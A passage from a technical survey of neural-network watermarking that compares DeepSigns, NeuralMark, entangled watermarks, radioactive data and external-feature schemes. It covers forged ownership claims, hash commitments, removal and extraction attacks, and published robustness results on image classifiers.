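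They did not test DeepSigns, but it reads the mark with the same algebra, using activation averages in place of weights, so the same forgery works. Someone forging a claim has even more freedom with DeepSigns, because the key also includes the trigger images.

Fan and colleagues found that the products from the forged matrix, before rounding to bits, had a different distribution from those of the real one. A judge could check how far each product lies from zero, since real embedding pushes the products away from it. This is a weak defence, because a forger could generate many random columns and keep only those with large products.

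Fan and colleagues' own remedy was to make the model's accuracy depend on the key. In their passport layers, the secret key helps set the scale and offset of the layer's outputs. With a forged key, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. According to Liu and colleagues, later researchers found substitute keys that kept the accuracy high.

### Fixing the key in advance

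A simpler reply is to make claimants commit to their keys. Before releasing a model, the owner computes a cryptographic hash of the model and the whole key, and publishes the hash somewhere that records the date. The hash reveals nothing useful, but the owner can't later substitute a different key without changing the hash. In a dispute, the owner shows the key to the judge, who recomputes the hash and checks the date.

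The commitment stops a claimant from flipping columns after seeing a model, provided that it was made before the model's release. Liu and colleagues add that if both sides have made commitments, the earlier date shows which claim came first.

They also show how a claimant can cheat in advance when the evidence is a set of trigger images and the labels a model gives them. A dishonest claimant prepares images that many different models mislabel in the same way, registers them, and waits for a competitor to release a model. The claimant needs no access to that model, only data similar to its training data.

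Liu and colleagues tested six such schemes. The false claims passed the averaged threshold every time, and passed the stricter threshold, set from known copies, for all but one scheme. They also worked against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition. For one scheme, 68% of the forged triggers matched there, above all of its thresholds, which ranged from 26% to 59%. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar weakness in model fingerprints, which identify a model by its existing behaviour without adding a mark.

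Liu and colleagues leave DeepSigns out of this analysis because its check uses activations, and they dismiss it along with weight marks as too easy to remove. But DeepSigns is still open to false claims. A claimant could make one with a valid commitment by choosing a matrix in which every column for a 1 has only positive entries and every column for a 0 has only negative ones. Averages taken after ReLU are never negative, so almost any ReLU network with a layer of the right width would yield the full signature.

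A judge would spot this crude matrix at a glance, and requiring claimants to generate A with a standard random-number routine would exclude subtler versions. Liu and colleagues suggest a more general test, in which the judge trains several independent models and rejects any claim that matches all of them. Training these models costs money, and a claimant who can probe them could design a key that avoids matching them.

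Commitment also needs a trusted timestamping service or a blockchain, which may not be available. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model that anyone had timestamped.

The zero-knowledge version of DeepSigns also needs a commitment. Sheybani and colleagues assume that the claimant follows the protocol. A dishonest claimant could construct a secret key and matching signature for any network, so proving knowledge of such a pair would not establish ownership. The proof would also have to show that the key is the one the claimant committed to earlier.

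### Deriving the signature from the key

The other reply takes away the claimant's freedom to choose the signature. In NeuralMark, the weight-based scheme from *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, the signature is a hash of the matrix:

b = H(A)

The owner can add a name or other text to the hash. A judge accepts a claim only if b is the hash of A and at least 88.29% of the bits match, which is at least 227 bits of a 256-bit signature. Yao and colleagues calculate that a forged key passes with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸.

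Their forgery test adds little to that calculation because the ten forgeries used random keys, which would fail in almost any scheme. The evidence of protection comes from the formula, but it gives the odds for a single attempt, and a forger can keep generating keys until one passes.

This is why a hashed signature needs a much stricter threshold than an honest owner's single test. Matching 96 of 128 bits by luck takes about 160 million attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can manage. To reduce the odds of a chance match to 2⁻¹²⁸, the judge would have to require all 128 bits to match. If odds of 2⁻⁸⁰ were good enough, up to ten bits could be wrong. DeepSigns could hold at most 128 bits in the published tests, so its limited capacity matters more than Darvish Rouhani and colleagues acknowledged.

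Hashing the matrix is also not enough if the claimant can choose which numbers to read. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a forger takes a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so that each bit is the sign of one weight. The forger hashes this matrix and then passes both checks by picking 256 weights from the model whose signs match the bits of the hash.

NeuralMark prevents this by using the signature to select the weights. It repeats b along the list of weights, keeps those that line up with a 1, and repeats the process on the weights it kept, four times in the image classifiers. It then averages the remaining weights into the vector that A multiplies.

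Yao and colleagues did not apply their method to activations. If it were used there, a forger could generate the matrix A honestly, hash it, and then adjust the pixels of a few trigger images until their average activations yielded the signature. To prevent this, the hash would have to cover the trigger images and the choice of layer as well as A.

Even a complete hash cannot establish who marked a model first, since a thief can generate a proper key and add a second valid mark to a stolen model. Yao and colleagues respond that only the owner can produce a version without the thief's mark. That argument works if the owner has kept such a version and a trusted verifier can tell that it isn't a different model. A dated commitment would establish the order more directly, so hashing and commitment work best together.

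## Tests on image classifiers, 2018–2022

In 2018 and 2019, DeepSigns tested its own marked networks by fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting them. It found wrong bits in the mark only when a network had been pruned so heavily that it had also lost much of its accuracy. In 2021 a group at the University of Waterloo removed the mark in several ways while keeping the networks nearly as accurate. These results mostly concern different attacks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Almost all of the networks were image classifiers much smaller than the models of 2026, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

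### The developers' own tests

Darvish Rouhani and colleagues marked the layer just before the output in three networks. They put a 4-bit signature in a small classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another in a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They put a 128-bit signature in a WideResNet, a much deeper and more accurate CIFAR-10 classifier. The researchers did not mark a hidden layer in their ImageNet classifier.

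To test fine-tuning, they dropped both regularisers and trained each network further on its original training data. They did this for 50, 100 and 200 epochs, or full passes through the data. Training these networks from scratch takes about 300 epochs, so the longest test was two thirds as long as the original training. The BER, averaged over ten runs, was zero every time. The 2019 paper gives these figures:

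| Network | Signature | Accuracy when marked | After 50 epochs | After 100 | After 200 | BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 bits | 98.13% | 98.21% | 98.20% | 98.18% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 4 bits | 80.70% | 77.47% | 78.41% | 78.89% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 128 bits | 92.02% | 91.79% | 91.74% | 91.80% | 0 |

These tests were less demanding than their length suggests. They used the final learning rate from the original training, which sets the size of each training step and is usually small by that point. They also reused the original training data, including the trigger images with their usual labels. Because the network had already learned this data, further training had little to correct and was unlikely to change the activations much.

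Darvish Rouhani and colleagues argue that a thief who tried a higher learning rate would badly damage the network's accuracy, but they report no test at a higher rate. They may be right about a thief with little data. A thief with the whole training set, as in the test they ran, could probably repair the damage, since a network trained from scratch starts from random weights and still becomes accurate.

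The 2018 version of the paper contains a harsher test, apparently by accident. In that version, fine-tuning reduced the small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 70.11% after 50 epochs and 59.86% after 200, yet Darvish Rouhani and colleagues still read all four bits correctly. A network that loses 20 points of accuracy has changed a great deal, so this is better evidence of robustness than the milder result that replaced it. Neither version explains the drop. The other two networks' accuracies are identical in both versions, to the hundredth of a percentage point, even though the clustering term in the loss is different, so it is unclear which form of the term produced the published results.

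The 2019 DeepSigns paper reports that, when the remaining weights were fine-tuned to recover accuracy, the mark tolerated up to 90% pruning on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10. Bit errors became common only once accuracy had fallen sharply, so a thief could not remove the mark this way and keep a useful network. However, the paper says elsewhere that DeepSigns is robust up to 80% pruning on the WideResNet, without explaining how this fits with the 99% figure.

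The overwriting attack also left the bit error rate at zero. The attacker in that test knew which layer held the mark but did not have the owner's key. The paper also reports that the mark in its film-review classifier withstood the same three attacks.

### Weights against activations

Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2018) also compared DeepSigns with the 2017 weight scheme in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*. They ran the published code for the weight scheme on the same three networks. Three of the five researchers had developed DeepSigns, so the test was not independent.

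The two schemes often performed similarly. Both kept the networks accurate, survived fine-tuning on the original data, and gave a bit error rate of around 0.5 on unmarked networks. The comparison lists the accuracy of the unmarked small CIFAR-10 network as 78.47% in some entries and 80.60% in others, so DeepSigns' apparent gain of two points on that network may be only normal variation between training runs.

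The weight mark did slightly better under pruning. In 2018, Chen and colleagues used each scheme to put 128 bits in the same layer of the WideResNet, and both marks survived a wide range of pruning rates. The 2019 DeepSigns paper reports the opposite ranking, with DeepSigns surviving 80% pruning and the weight scheme only 65%. The 2018 result deserves more trust because it comes from a side-by-side test and favored the other scheme over the researchers' own. It is also plausible, because pruning small weights barely changes the sums that a weight mark depends on, but changes a marked layer's activations both directly and through every earlier layer.

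Overwriting produced a much larger difference. Chen and colleagues varied the length of the attacker's signature, expressed as a multiple of the number of weights or activations that carried the mark:

| Attacker's bits per weight or activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bits in the weight mark | 30.9% | 41% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
| Wrong bits in the DeepSigns mark | none | none | none | none |

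At a ratio of three, the weight mark was no more readable than a random string. The zeros for DeepSigns show that its mark survived, but part of that survival may reflect a failed attempt to embed the second mark. The theoretical ceiling is about two random bits per activation, so the attacker's signature was too long at ratios of three and four. Even at a ratio of one, it needed four times as many bits per activation as DeepSigns had managed in a 512-unit layer. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the attacker's signature could be read afterwards.

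This can't be the whole explanation, because the weight scheme has a similar ceiling and its mark was still badly damaged. The result supports the developers' claim that activations resist overwriting better than weights. But neither paper reports an attack with a much stronger regulariser, like the one Yao and colleagues later used to break the weight mark.

### An outside test of eleven schemes

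Most developers had tested only their own scheme, against a short list of attacks. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt eleven schemes and tested them all against the same, much larger set of attacks. They published the study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022 and released their code as the *Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox*.

Seven of the schemes train a network to give identifying answers to chosen inputs. Another, DAWN, changes a small share of the answers while the model is in use. The remaining three are white-box schemes: the 2017 weight scheme, a close relative called DeepMarks, and DeepSigns. Some attacks alter the inputs before they reach the network, some modify the network itself, and some train a new network on its answers.

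Lukas and colleagues used a WideResNet with 94.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 75.48% accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10, with 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. This was the first test described here to put a DeepSigns signature in a hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier.

The researchers gave the thief less data than the DeepSigns developers had. For attacks that modify a network, the owner kept two thirds of the training images and the thief got the other third, with either the correct labels or labels predicted by the marked model. For extraction, the thief had the whole training set but no correct labels. They reasoned that a thief with plenty of labelled data could train a model honestly. They measured how long each attack took but set no limit on computing time.

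An attack succeeded if it made the mark unreadable and lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points. The baseline was the marked network's accuracy, so any accuracy already lost by embedding the mark did not count towards the five points.

#### When a mark counts as gone

To decide how many bits must match, Lukas and colleagues measured how well random keys matched unmarked networks. For each scheme, they generated 100 keys with 100-bit messages and tested them on 30 networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal curve to the results and set the threshold so that an unmarked network should pass 5% of the time. For DeepSigns, the threshold was 0.525 on CIFAR-10 and 0.585 on ImageNet, so a 100-bit message needed 53 and 59 correct bits, respectively.

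A fair coin gives at least 59 heads in 100 tosses about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But it gives at least 53 about 31% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 threshold of 53 looks too low. A threshold that low favours the owner, because a thief has to scramble nearly the whole signature before the mark counts as gone. The 5% target is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it would be far too high for an accusation of theft.

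#### Choosing the settings

A scheme can also fail a test because of badly chosen settings. Lukas and colleagues addressed this by treating the choice of settings as a game between the owner and the thief. They ran each setting of an attack against each setting of a scheme and recorded a payoff for the thief, which was zero if the attack failed and the accuracy of the thief's copy if it succeeded. The owner tries to keep this payoff low.

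Suppose a scheme has two settings. The best attack on setting A leaves the thief with a 93% accurate copy, and the best attack on setting B leaves a 90% accurate one. The owner then chooses B, and the thief uses the best attack against it. If some setting defeated every attack, the owner would choose it, the payoff would be zero, and the scheme would count as robust.

They call the result a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. In effect, it gives the owner the setting with the least bad worst case. For DeepSigns, though, their appendix lists only one configuration per data set, so the owner had no other setting to choose. A different layer or a stronger regulariser might have done better or worse.

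#### Putting DeepSigns into ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues reproduced the published scheme by embedding 10 bits in each of the ten class centres. On ImageNet, they could not get it to work with more than one marked class. The network's accuracy kept falling during training, and the regulariser did not converge. They did not have the original code to compare with their own.

They avoided this by putting all 100 bits in the centre of a single class and following every two batches of ordinary training with one that embedded the mark. Training then became stable. Most schemes lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on either data set, but DeepSigns lowered it by more than three on ImageNet, a loss few owners would accept in a commercial model.

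This casts doubt on how well DeepSigns scales but does not prove that it scales poorly. Bellafqira and Coatrieux had to guess at parts of the method, and someone with the original code or more time to adjust the settings might have got better results.

### Attacks that modify the network

Lukas and colleagues print individual results for a selection of attacks. These are the results for DeepSigns:

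| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the inputs | Survived | Survived |
| Forcing the weights to shrink, then fine-tuning | Survived | Survived |
| Searching for a hidden trigger and training it away | Survived | Survived |
| Reordering the hidden units | Removed | Removed |
| Shifting the filters, then fine-tuning | Removed | Removed |
| Retraining from the network's answers | Removed | Removed |
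| The same, with a different architecture | Removed | Removed |
| The same, starting from a pre-trained network | Removed | Removed |
| Extraction with images from another source | Removed | No accurate copy |

The selection leaves out plain fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting, the three attacks the DeepSigns developers used. Lukas and colleagues ran all three, with pruning rates of up to 95%, but their paper gives no separate DeepSigns figures for them. It therefore does not directly confirm or contradict the developers' results.

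The best independent evidence that DeepSigns can withstand ordinary fine-tuning is indirect. On both data sets, it survived the attack that forces the weights to shrink. This attack first pushes the weights far from their original values, which reduces accuracy, and then fine-tunes the network to restore it. That is harsher than continued training at a low learning rate. However, the watermark counted as surviving if at least 53% or 59% of its bits were correct, whereas the DeepSigns developers had required all of them to be correct.

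The search for a hidden trigger was unlikely to work because it looks for a pattern that makes a network produce unusual outputs, and DeepSigns' trigger images are ordinary training photographs that the network classifies as usual.

A thief can reorder the hidden units without any training and without changing the network's outputs. DeepSigns was the only one of the eleven schemes to fail this test. The marked averages are all still in the network, but the mark can't be read because their order no longer matches the rows of the matrix A.

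Lukas and colleagues assumed that a thief would always use this attack, because it has no drawback. They therefore count DeepSigns as vulnerable even to attacks that only change the inputs, although blurring alone did not remove its watermark. This one weakness accounts for much of DeepSigns' poor results, so readers who see only the summary could wrongly conclude that it is weak against everything.

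Lukas and colleagues designed the filter-shifting attack against the 2017 scheme and DeepMarks, which both extract the mark from an average of a layer's filters. The attack moves all the filters in each convolutional layer away from that average, then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy. It was the only modification that removed the 2017 mark, and it also removed the DeepSigns mark.

They do not explain why an attack on weights worked against a mark in the activations. A likely reason is that activations depend on every earlier layer, so changing any of those layers can disturb the mark. Systematically altering every filter could well shift the activations of all the trigger images in a similar way, and averaging does not remove such a shift.

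### Copies made from the network's answers

None of the extraction attacks left a readable DeepSigns mark in an accurate copy. In the simplest attack, the thief trains a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the probabilities that the marked network gives for each class. The copy has a layer of the same size and in the same position as the marked one, so the owner can try to read the signature from it, but on both data sets too few bits matched.

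Lukas and colleagues also used a different architecture, DenseNet-121, for the copy. In a third version, called transfer learning, they took a network that Google had already trained on other photographs and trained it on the marked network's answers. Both count as successful removals, but the new networks have no layer that corresponds to the marked one, so the owner has nowhere to apply the matrix A. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure for reading a white-box mark isn't defined for a different architecture.

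The thief still benefits. But only the version with the same design tests whether the copy picks up the signature from the original model's answers, and in that version it did not.

In the remaining attack, the thief had only photographs from an unrelated collection. On CIFAR-10, this attack removed all three white-box marks but left almost all the others in place. On ImageNet, it could not produce an accurate copy, so it failed whether or not the mark survived. The paper's table records this as a success for DeepSigns, which could mislead readers who do not check the text.

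Extracting a CIFAR-10 model by retraining from random weights took at least 20,000 unlabelled images, and extracting one by transfer learning took about 5,000. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000. Lukas and colleagues estimated that training the ImageNet network from scratch took 100 hours on a single rented graphics processor and cost $43, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10.

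They use these prices to argue that watermark designers should not assume a thief lacks computing power. This is convincing for 2021 image classifiers. The argument may not hold for a language model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train, though even there a thief may find copying much cheaper than training from scratch.

### No scheme survived everything

Lukas and colleagues found at least one successful attack on each of the eleven schemes, including DeepSigns. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove any of the marks and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removal lowered accuracy by up to three points for the most resistant scheme and by at most two for the rest. A combination of two attacks removed all eleven marks on both data sets, so a thief would not need to know which scheme the owner had used.

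On ImageNet, the white-box schemes' marks took the least time to remove. On CIFAR-10, removing the DeepSigns mark took almost no time, which is expected because reordering the units is enough to remove it.

Marks were generally harder to remove from ImageNet models, but some attacks worked only on those models. Lukas and colleagues concluded that a mark's robustness on one data set does not establish robustness on another. They recommended testing on both small and large data sets, and reporting how much data the attacker had. Few earlier tests met this standard. For example, the hidden-layer tests of DeepSigns used no data set larger than CIFAR-10.

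### The mark in the output layer

DeepSigns' other mark is in the network's answers to 20 strange images. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues tested this mark on ImageNet and still detected it after 10 and 20 epochs of fine-tuning. The original training took 90 epochs.

Overwriting did more damage, with an average of 8 to 11 of the 20 images losing their intended label, depending on the network. The mark still counted as present because so few labels would match by chance. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, two matches out of 20 were enough to detect it.

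The pruning figures for the output-layer mark are confusing. In 2018, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues reported that it tolerated 60% pruning on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10, far below the limits for the hidden-layer mark. In 2019 they reported limits of 90% for MNIST and 99% for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without separating the two marks. The ImageNet figure must be for the output-layer mark, because the output layer was the only one they marked in that model.

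*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gave a much more negative assessment of such marks. The study covered schemes that identify a model by its answers to secret inputs. It included DeepSigns' output-layer mark but not its hidden-layer signature, so the results do not apply to the feature-based watermark. The attacks included fine-tuning, pruning, extraction, and attempts to forge an ownership claim or plant a rival one. The attacker had half of the test images, which the marked network had not trained on.

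*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* concluded that the leading trigger-set schemes fail to prove ownership. It attributed this to inadequate testing by the schemes' developers, who had tried too few attacks and overlooked attackers who adapt to the scheme in use. The Waterloo group independently made the same two criticisms, and both apply to the original tests of DeepSigns' hidden-layer mark.

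### Why the results differ

The tests differed most in what the attackers knew and tried. DeepSigns tested its mark against fine-tuning and pruning, which people apply to networks for ordinary reasons, and only its overwriting test involved someone who knew about the scheme. Lukas and colleagues assumed that the thief knew the scheme but not the key. Reordering the units is an obvious move for anyone who knows how DeepSigns reads its mark, but it would hardly occur to someone only trying to make a network smaller or more accurate.

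The earlier argument about drift relied on keeping A secret, but reordering the units and extracting the model both work without knowing A. Reordering breaks the match between the averages and the matrix, and extraction produces a network that never had the marked averages, so a larger margin doesn't help against either attack.

The attackers' data also affected the results, in ways that partly offset each other. The developers' attacker had the full training set with correct labels, which is more than a real thief would usually have, but used it only for gentle training that was unlikely to change the network much. The Waterloo thief had a third of the images and trained on them more aggressively. For extraction, that thief had all the images, which is a generous assumption. In practice, someone without half a million suitable photographs could not have copied the ImageNet model by these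 methods.

Darvish Rouhani and colleagues required every bit to be correct, whereas the Waterloo threshold allowed 47 wrong bits in 100 on CIFAR-10 and 41 in 100 on ImageNet. The Waterloo test was therefore far more lenient towards the owner, but the mark still proved easier to remove than in the original tests. Under the original rule, DeepSigns would have failed against all the same attacks and perhaps some that it survived.

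Signature length mostly affects how precisely a test can measure the error rate. Ten runs with a 4-bit signature give 40 readings. Even if these were fully independent, zero errors in 40 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, or around seven wrong bits in a 100-bit signature. Ten runs with 128 bits give 1,280 readings and lower that limit to about 0.2%. The WideResNet result therefore provides most of the evidence in the developers' fine-tuning tests, and the two networks with 4-bit signatures add little.

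Signature length does not explain the Waterloo results, although a longer signature can also be more fragile. Lukas and colleagues marked much wider layers, with 24,576 activations on CIFAR-10 and 25,088 on ImageNet. For 100 bits in 25,088 activations, Gardner's formula gives a best guaranteed margin of about 16, compared with 11 for 4 bits in 512, so in theory their signatures had plenty of room. Another reason for caution is that the marks were in different layers, and a mark just before the output may respond differently to changes elsewhere in the network.

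Neither group tested fine-tuning for a different task, which is probably the most common change to a published model. The developers continued training on the original data, and the Waterloo tests assumed a thief who wanted a classifier for the same classes. Training for a new task could rearrange the hidden clusters that carry the signature, so the zeros from continued training may not apply.

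## Marks meant to pass into copied models, 2020–2026

Fine-tuning starts from the owner's weights, but extraction usually trains a copy from random weights, so the mark can reach the copy only through the original model's answers. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 are designed to pass the mark on by changing the features the original model learns, but none of them carries a multi-bit signature.

### Why the owner's projection reads noise

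The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activations f(x) below it by a matrix W, and the answers depend only on the product. For any invertible matrix R,

W f(x) = (W R⁻¹)(R f(x))

A copy with activations R f(x) and final weights W R⁻¹ therefore gives exactly the same outputs as the original. But its average activation on the trigger inputs is Rμ instead of μ. An owner who still uses the old matrix A reads the sign of Rμ·aⱼ instead of the sign of μ·aⱼ, which encoded the signature. If R is a random rotation, the two signs agree about half the time.

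The answers also leave the activations mostly unconstrained. In a ten-class classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer, W f(x) has only ten entries, so the activations can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any answer. A random column of A has about 98% of its squared length in those directions.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves more generally that two models can give almost identical probabilities while their internal representations are far from being linear transformations of each other.

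Trained copies may resemble the original more closely than in this worst case. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that distilled networks closely mimic how the original learns features. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distilled networks resemble one another more than other pairs of networks do, but its unit-by-unit comparison of copy and original was inconclusive. It found the resemblance in kernels, which record how similar a network makes each pair of images, and rotating all the activations leaves a kernel unchanged. A copy can therefore group images much as the original does even if the owner's matrix can't read the mark in it. Consistent with this, Lukas and colleagues could not read the DeepSigns mark even in copies with the original's design.

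Marks in a model's answers avoid the problem of coordinates, but extraction usually destroys them too. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ normally lie between 0 and 1, and it answers 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1. As a mark, it also answers 1 whenever x₂ = −1. A thief who queries it only with normal inputs gets a copy that computes σ(0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1), which is nearly the right rule for those inputs. At x₂ = −1 the copy answers 0, because none of the queries came from that region. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports the same outcome on all four real data sets it tested, where the extracted copies stayed accurate but matched the owner's triggers only at chance level.

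### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues examined the hidden units of a small digit classifier with an ordinary trigger-set mark and found that marked images activated fewer units than normal images did, and different ones. Someone who copies the model by querying it only with normal images therefore learns little about the units that hold the mark. Jia and colleagues' scheme trains the network to use the same units for both kinds of image.

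The owner picks a source class and an unrelated target class, adds a small pattern such as a white square to images from the source class, and trains the network to assign them to the target class. To make their hidden features overlap with those of genuine target images, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N activation vectors xᵢ that belong to two groups, marked and genuine, it is

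SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(Sᵢ / Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T), over the other points j in the same group as i

Uᵢ = Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T), over all the other points k

The temperature T sets how quickly the influence of distant points fades. Suppose T = 1, and a point has one neighbour from its own group at distance 1 and two points from the other group at distance 3. Its term is close to zero. If the other two points move in to distance 1, the ratio becomes 1/3 and the term rises to 1.10. A high value means that the groups overlap, so the owner subtracts the loss, summed over the layers, from the usual cross-entropy:

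L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

Here κ sets the strength of the entanglement. It is zero for batches of ordinary images and positive for the occasional batches that contain marked ones.

The owner reads this mark from the model's answers, so it is not strictly a feature-based watermark. The check needs only query access and detects only whether the mark is present.

In the extraction test, the thief knew the network's design and had its training inputs, but not their labels. The thief trained a new network on the marked model's answers. The table gives the share of marked inputs that each model assigned to the target class, minus the share for an unmarked model:

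| Data | Ordinary mark: original | Ordinary mark: copy | Entangled mark: original | Entangled mark: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.98% | 0.31% | 99.9% | 65.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.76% | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.1% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.67% | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 75.6% | 5.68% | 94.24% | 24.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% |
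| CIFAR-100 | 8.37% | 8.31% | 67.87% | 21.55% |

Entanglement helps, but less on harder tasks. The CIFAR-10 figure for the copy varied by ±12.3 points, so some copies probably carried very little of the mark. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, but that level could mean accusing one innocent model in twenty. The scheme lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average and by about three for the deeper clothing classifier. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to more complex tasks without a large loss of accuracy is an open problem.

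Later results depend heavily on the setting. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) found that entangled marks kept 65% to 69% of their triggers in an extracted ResNet for three types of trigger, but only 8.5% for a fourth. The four rival schemes kept between 0% and 42%. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tested a different mark in networks that process graphs, and found that it reached 70% in distilled copies on one data set and 0% on two others. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) describes MarkErase, a 2025 attack on entangled marks that suppresses them during extraction and preserves the copy's main task.

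### Radioactive data

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for whether a model was trained on a particular image collection. A model owner who marks their training images can apply the same test to copies of the model.

For each class, the owner draws a random vector u of length 1. The owner then alters some of the class's images so that their features in an existing network, φ₀, shift along u. The altered image x̃ minimises

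−(φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x))·u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x)‖

The first term rewards movement along u, while the others keep the pixels and features close to the originals. The labels stay correct, and the changes are invisible to the naked eye.

A classifier scores each class by multiplying the features by a vector of weights w. Training adds multiples of the class's features to w, so if the features lean towards u, w will too. The owner measures this with the cosine

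c(u, w) = u·w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

For a model that wasn't trained on the marked images, u is a random direction, so in d dimensions the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. With 512 features, a cosine of 0.2 is 4.5 standard deviations above zero. Its p-value, the probability of a cosine at least that high by chance, is about 3 in a million. This p-value comes from the owner's random choice of key, so it requires no assumptions about how models trained without the marked images behave. The same is true of the match rate of an honestly drawn DeepSigns signature.

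Sablayrolles and colleagues combine the p-values of all the classes, so weak signals in many classes can add up to strong evidence. If each cosine were shifted by half a standard deviation, the sum of ten would be about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, and the sum of a thousand would be about 16.

The test also has to deal with the new coordinates of a network trained from scratch. Sablayrolles and colleagues run unmarked images through the suspect, whose features are φₜ(x), and through the network they used for marking. They then fit a matrix M such that

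φ₀(x) ≈ M φₜ(x)

and use it to express the suspect's class weights in the old coordinates before taking the cosine.

The owner of a DeepSigns model cannot safely use this step. DeepSigns puts the signature in the original network's own activations, so a matrix fitted to reproduce those activations could itself introduce the signature and make an unrelated model test positive. Radioactive data avoids this because the marking network does not depend on u.

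With 1% of ImageNet's images marked, a network trained from scratch gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Sablayrolles and colleagues also distilled a marked network into a new one and tested the copy:

| Share of images marked | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value in the copy | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹³⁸ |

They do not say which images they used for distillation. If some were marked, the copy could have learned the mark from the images as well as from the answers.

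Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, removed this doubt by extracting marked CIFAR classifiers with 100,000 unrelated ImageNet photographs. They also found that the original white-box test often failed on small data sets, even for models trained directly on marked images. With 500 images per class, the test needed more than 30 classes to work.

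Tekgul and Asokan got stronger results by fitting M on the marked images themselves. With 10% of the images marked, the p-value in the copy was about 10⁻⁸ for CIFAR-100 and 10⁻⁴ for CIFAR-10. It was 0.035 for a 30-class subset, just under their limit of 0.05, and 0.27 for a small ten-class subset. In principle, fitting M this way weakens the statistical guarantee because M now depends on the secret vectors. None of their three unmarked reference models tested positive, but three is a small sample.

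The cosine test requires the suspect model's weights and detects a chosen set of vectors that carry no message. A black-box variant checks whether the model has a lower loss on marked images than on their unmarked versions, but on ImageNet it worked only when at least 20% of the training images were marked. Sablayrolles and colleagues claim robustness only against people who are not looking for the mark, because analyzing the feature space would probably reveal the secret direction. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* extends the idea to text, where training on watermarked answers leaves a detectable trace in a language model.

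### Embedded external features

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, mark a model by redrawing 10% of the training images in the style of an oil painting, leaving the labels unchanged, and training on the mixture. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy from 91.99% to 91.79%. They expect a copy of the model to inherit some trace of the style even if the copier never uses a painted image.

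To detect the trace, the owner trains a second model without the painted images, and then a classifier that tells the two models apart. For a painted image x′ with label y, the classifier's input is

g(x′) = sgn(∇L(V(x′), y))

which records, for each weight in the model V, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The owner computes the same signs for the suspect and uses a t-test on ten images to check whether the classifier mistakes it for the marked model more often than it does the unmarked one. This detects only the presence of the mark. It needs the suspect's weights, and the reference models must have the suspect's design, so the owner may have to train new ones for each dispute.

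Li and colleagues compared their method with entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Smaller p-values are better for the owner in every row but the last:

| Suspect model | Entangled, CIFAR-10 | External features, CIFAR-10 | Entangled, ImageNet | External features, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Fine-tuned | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
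| Distilled with the training data | 0.33 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Distilled without any real images | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.46 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Extracted from labels | 0.62 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 10⁻³ |
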